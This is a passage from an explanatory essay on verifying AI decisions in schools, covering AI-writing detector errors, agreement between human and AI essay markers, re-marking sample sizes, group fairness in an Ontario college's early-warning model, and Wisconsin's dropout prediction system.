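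The figure also depends on how many students cheat. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, the same detector would catch 16 and wrongly flag about 20, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent. A university rarely knows how many students cheat, so it cannot calculate how likely a flagged student is to be innocent. Checking essays with a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

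People can see that a flag on its own is weak evidence without knowing how the detector works. However, these figures can't establish whether an accused student is one of the 18, so she needs other evidence, such as drafts, to show that she is.

### When markers agree

In educational testing, reliability means getting the same result when the assessment is repeated. Validity means measuring what the school intended to measure. A ten-word spelling test is reliable, because any two markers will give it the same score, but it is not a valid test of writing.

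*The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports how often human and AI judges agree at No More Marking, a British company that assesses children's writing. Judges look at two pieces of writing and choose the better one, and software turns many of these choices into scores. On creative writing, two human judges agree about 85% of the time. The company's AI judges agree with the human judges 82% to 83% of the time, and the AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do.

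These are good results, since guessing would produce 50% agreement. But agreement can hide a bias that both sides share. Suppose the shorter piece is better in 20 of 100 pairs, and both the human and the AI always choose the longer piece. They would agree on all 100 pairs and be wrong about 20 of them.

Average agreement can also be high when agreement for one group is poor. If a tenth of the comparisons involve a second-language writer, and the AI agrees with human judges on 60% of those and 85% of the others, the overall figure is 82.5%. That is within the range Christodoulou and Wheadon report, although nothing they report suggests their system has this problem.

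Christodoulou and Wheadon recognise that agreement alone isn't enough, noting that an AI that measured only essay length would be reliable but meaningless. They therefore looked for other signs of validity. The AI's scores rise with age, quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected. A child's scores in one session also predict their scores in the next about as well when AI judges as when humans do. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because older children also tend to write more. A judge that only counted words would probably give older children higher scores too, and rank the same children near the top each time.

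Christodoulou's review of the largest disagreements between humans and the AI is more persuasive. Most happened because a person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. In those cases, the AI may be the better judge, and a low agreement figure would count unfairly against it.

The evidence comes from people with an interest in the result. Christodoulou is the company's director of education, Wheadon is its chief executive, and their article invites schools to try the service. They write that they can't find a way to get an undeserved top mark from the AI, but an outsider who would benefit from one might try harder. They still plan to test the system with attacks and to compare its scores with reading and mathematics tests. Meanwhile, humans make 10% of the judgements, so that people see every piece twice.

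In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson also concludes that agreement with human marks does not establish validity. A model trained on human marks can learn the markers' biases, and studies have found that AI marking performs differently across demographic groups. Williamson finds no general case for the validity of AI marking in high-stakes qualifications and asks for evidence about each qualification and the students who take it. Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the only marker.

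### Seven checks

A school can verify a decision by combining several kinds of evidence. It makes sense to start with the records, because even thorough testing of a model won't help a student whose data are wrong.

| Check | Errors it can find |
|---|---|
| Compare the input with the original records | A wrong number of absences, a missing grade, another student's essay |
| Confirm that the software applied the right rule | Last year's marking criteria, a wrong threshold, the wrong way of measuring distance |
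| Re-mark a sample without seeing the first marks | Marks that are too high or too low |
| Compare errors between groups of students | A model that works well on average but badly for some students |
| Change the input and run the model again | Effects of length, a name or chance |
| Follow what happens to students later | Predictions that don't come true, and help that doesn't work |
| Offer an appeal to someone new | Mistakes about one student that the data cannot show |

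A clerk can check both the data and the rule in the two-feature formula in minutes. Nobody can redo a language model's calculation by hand, but the school can log the essay, the instructions, the criteria and the model version. The school could then tell whether the grader had received the wrong criteria and whether the vendor had changed the model since the school last tested it. The log would not show whether the grader followed the right criteria when it had them.

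This check still requires the school or vendor to disclose the rule, because nobody can confirm that software applied a rule they don't know. That is why the Houston teachers could not check their scores.

### How many essays should a school re-mark?

Suppose a school picks 300 of its AI-marked essays at random, and a second marker who can't see the AI's marks finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 essays is (1 − p)^300. The school can look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

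(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The school can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, a sample this large would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Suppose that 15 of the 300 essays came from students who are new to English. The second marker found no errors in those either, but the same calculation for 15 essays gives a limit of about 18%. Even if the grader were wrong about one in six of these students, a sample of 15 would have a reasonable chance of containing no errors. To lower the limit to 1% for this group, the school would have to re-mark about 300 of their essays. A small school may not have that many, so it would need to pool its results with other schools that use the same grader for the same task.

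The calculation assumes that the second marker is always right, which is doubtful for essays. Two human judges disagree on 15% of pairs, so a school will rarely find 300 essays without a disagreement. The school first has to decide how large a difference counts as an error, and it needs a third marker or a panel to settle disputes. Even a panel may share the AI's bias towards long essays.

The sample must also be random. If the school re-marks only the essays that students complain about, it will find few of the marks that are too high.

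### Errors that fall on one group

A school that compares groups must decide which errors to count. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters, using records from a public college in Ontario. The college bought software that builds its early-warning model automatically, and staff can see little of that process. The researchers could not experiment on the college's model, so they built a replica of the same general type from 168,550 student records, keeping back a quarter of them for testing.

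The replica predicted at enrolment whether students would complete their programme on time. Among those who didn't, it had wrongly predicted success for 56% of the women and 41% of the men. The figure was 67% for students over 35 and 43% for those under 25. An adviser working from a list of flagged students would not hear about the students it missed until they were already in trouble.

McConvey and colleagues then tried six methods that make predictions fairer by adjusting a model's outputs. A college can often use these methods when its contract doesn't let it change the model itself. Earlier mathematical work had proved that no method can equalise every measure of fairness when groups succeed at different rates, so each method favours some measures over others.

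One of them aimed to recognise successful men and women equally well. Before the adjustment, the replica predicted success for 97% of the women who succeeded and 93% of the men who did. Afterwards, both figures were above 99%. The method achieved this by predicting success for nearly everyone, so the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men.

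Two other methods, as the researchers implemented them, treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. In the comparison of domestic and international students, that was the international students, even though the replica already predicted success for them more often. One method raised the share of struggling international students it missed from 56% to 77%. Another flagged about half the students in every group. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, that would give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

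McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make the numbers on a dashboard more equal while the errors that affect students remain or get worse. To avoid being misled, a college can count how many struggling students in each group are not offered help, as well as checking the measure that a method tries to equalise. Even that count provides little information about very small groups, such as the 42 students in the test data who had no recorded gender or were recorded as neither male nor female.

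The exact percentages may not apply to the college's real system, because the researchers could not compare the replica's predictions with it. The college also counts a student who transfers elsewhere as unsuccessful, so some of the "struggling" students may have been doing well. But the study shows that a group comparison can find serious faults without an explanation of any score. Repairing those faults is harder, because the college would have to change the features, the training data or the definition of success, and the vendor controls much of that. Günther and Kasirzadeh's case for access to the design is strongest when faults need repair.

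### Running the model again

Earlier sections described how a researcher can add filler to an essay, or change an applicant's postcode, and see whether the output changes. An even simpler test is to run the same input again. Williamson notes that a language model may not give the same response the same mark every time. If an essay gets 68 in one run and 63 in the next, and the grade boundary is 65, its grade depends on chance.

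Reruns can also test what happens when an input fails, as the sensor on the Boeing did. A school could blank out the attendance column to see whether the early-warning system reports missing data or treats every student as having perfect attendance. These tests find only the influences someone thinks to try, although research on a model's internals may suggest others to test. They also can't show which of two marks is right. If a student's mark rises when her name is removed, her name is affecting the mark when it shouldn't, but the essay may deserve either mark or neither.

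### Accurate predictions and better results

A school can eventually check whether a prediction came true. Wisconsin has an unusually long record of predictions from its Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023. The system was a black box that used many decision trees to combine over 40 features into an estimate of each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared its predictions for about 215,000 students in grade 8 with what happened later:

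| Risk label | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|
| Low | 97% |
| Moderate | 83% |
| High | Under 70% |

The system ranked students by risk fairly well, but it greatly underestimated their chances of graduating, especially for White students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, it gave White students a score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would have helped White students before non-White students at equal risk.

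The state wanted more students to graduate, and accurate predictions don't prove that they did. Successful help can even make a model look less accurate, because when a high-risk label leads to help that works, the student graduates and the prediction looks wrong. Effective help can also mislead a model during training. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk of dying.

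Perdomo and colleagues separated the effect of the label from the student's underlying risk by looking at students close to the cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's estimated chance of graduating, and labelled the student high-risk if the result, u, was below 0.785. Students at 0.784 and 0.786 are almost identical, but only one of them gets the label. The effect of the label is

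effect = average of (Y with a high-risk label − Y with a moderate-risk label), at u = 0.785

where Y is 1 if the student graduates on time and 0 if not. Nobody can observe both values for one student, so the researchers fitted a line to the results on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the lines. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

The high-risk label appeared to raise the graduation rate by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the label may have helped a good deal or done nothing. The estimate comes from 1,888 students near the cut-off, in districts that had logged in to the system at least once a year. It provides little evidence about students far below the cut-off, who may need help most.

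Schools may not have known what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Other trials of such systems have also found small effects. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 73 schools in the American Midwest, about half of which introduced an early-warning system. After a year, fewer students in those schools were chronically absent, but the researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured, such as suspensions and low grades.

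Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and students' individual features added little to a model's predictions once it included data on their school and district. The researchers calculate that directing help by school and district would have raised graduation at least as much as directing it by individual score. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". They assume that help works about equally well for all students who are not already very likely to graduate, and they warn against applying the calculation to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

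An explanation of one student's score could not have answered any of these questions. A counsellor might have learned from it that absences had raised the score, but not whether a high-risk label led to help that worked, or whether the money would have done more good if the state had given it to five schools.

However, outcomes arrive late. A student in grade 8 graduates more than four years later. Wisconsin trained new models every year, so by then the record covers a model the state has already replaced. For some decisions, the outcome is never known. A university that rejects an applicant doesn't find out how she would have done there.

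### An appeal to someone new

All of these checks can succeed even when the decision about one student is wrong. Her absences may have been for an exchange trip, or she may be able to show drafts of an essay that a detector flagged. An appeal can reveal such mistakes because she can add evidence that the model didn't have.

The person who hears the appeal should have taken no part in the original decision, unlike the officer at Adelphi who reviewed his own finding. Getting Smart warns against "ceremonial" oversight, in which a rushed teacher approves whatever the software recommends. It asks for reviewers who know the context, have enough time and can overrule the software. In a dispute about a mark, the reviewer should also grade the essay before seeing the AI's mark or comment.

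To appeal, a student needs her data, the criteria and the school's reasons for the decision. These are close to what Zerilli and colleagues mean by practical reasons, and the school can give them without describing the model's internal computation.

Appeals are a poor substitute for the other checks. They miss marks that are too high, and a student whom an early-warning system wrongly rates as safe may never learn that it assessed her, so she wouldn't know to appeal. But the results of appeals can improve the other checks. If a school overturns five accusations based on a detector's results in one term, and all five students are second-language writers, it should test the detector on that group before using it again.
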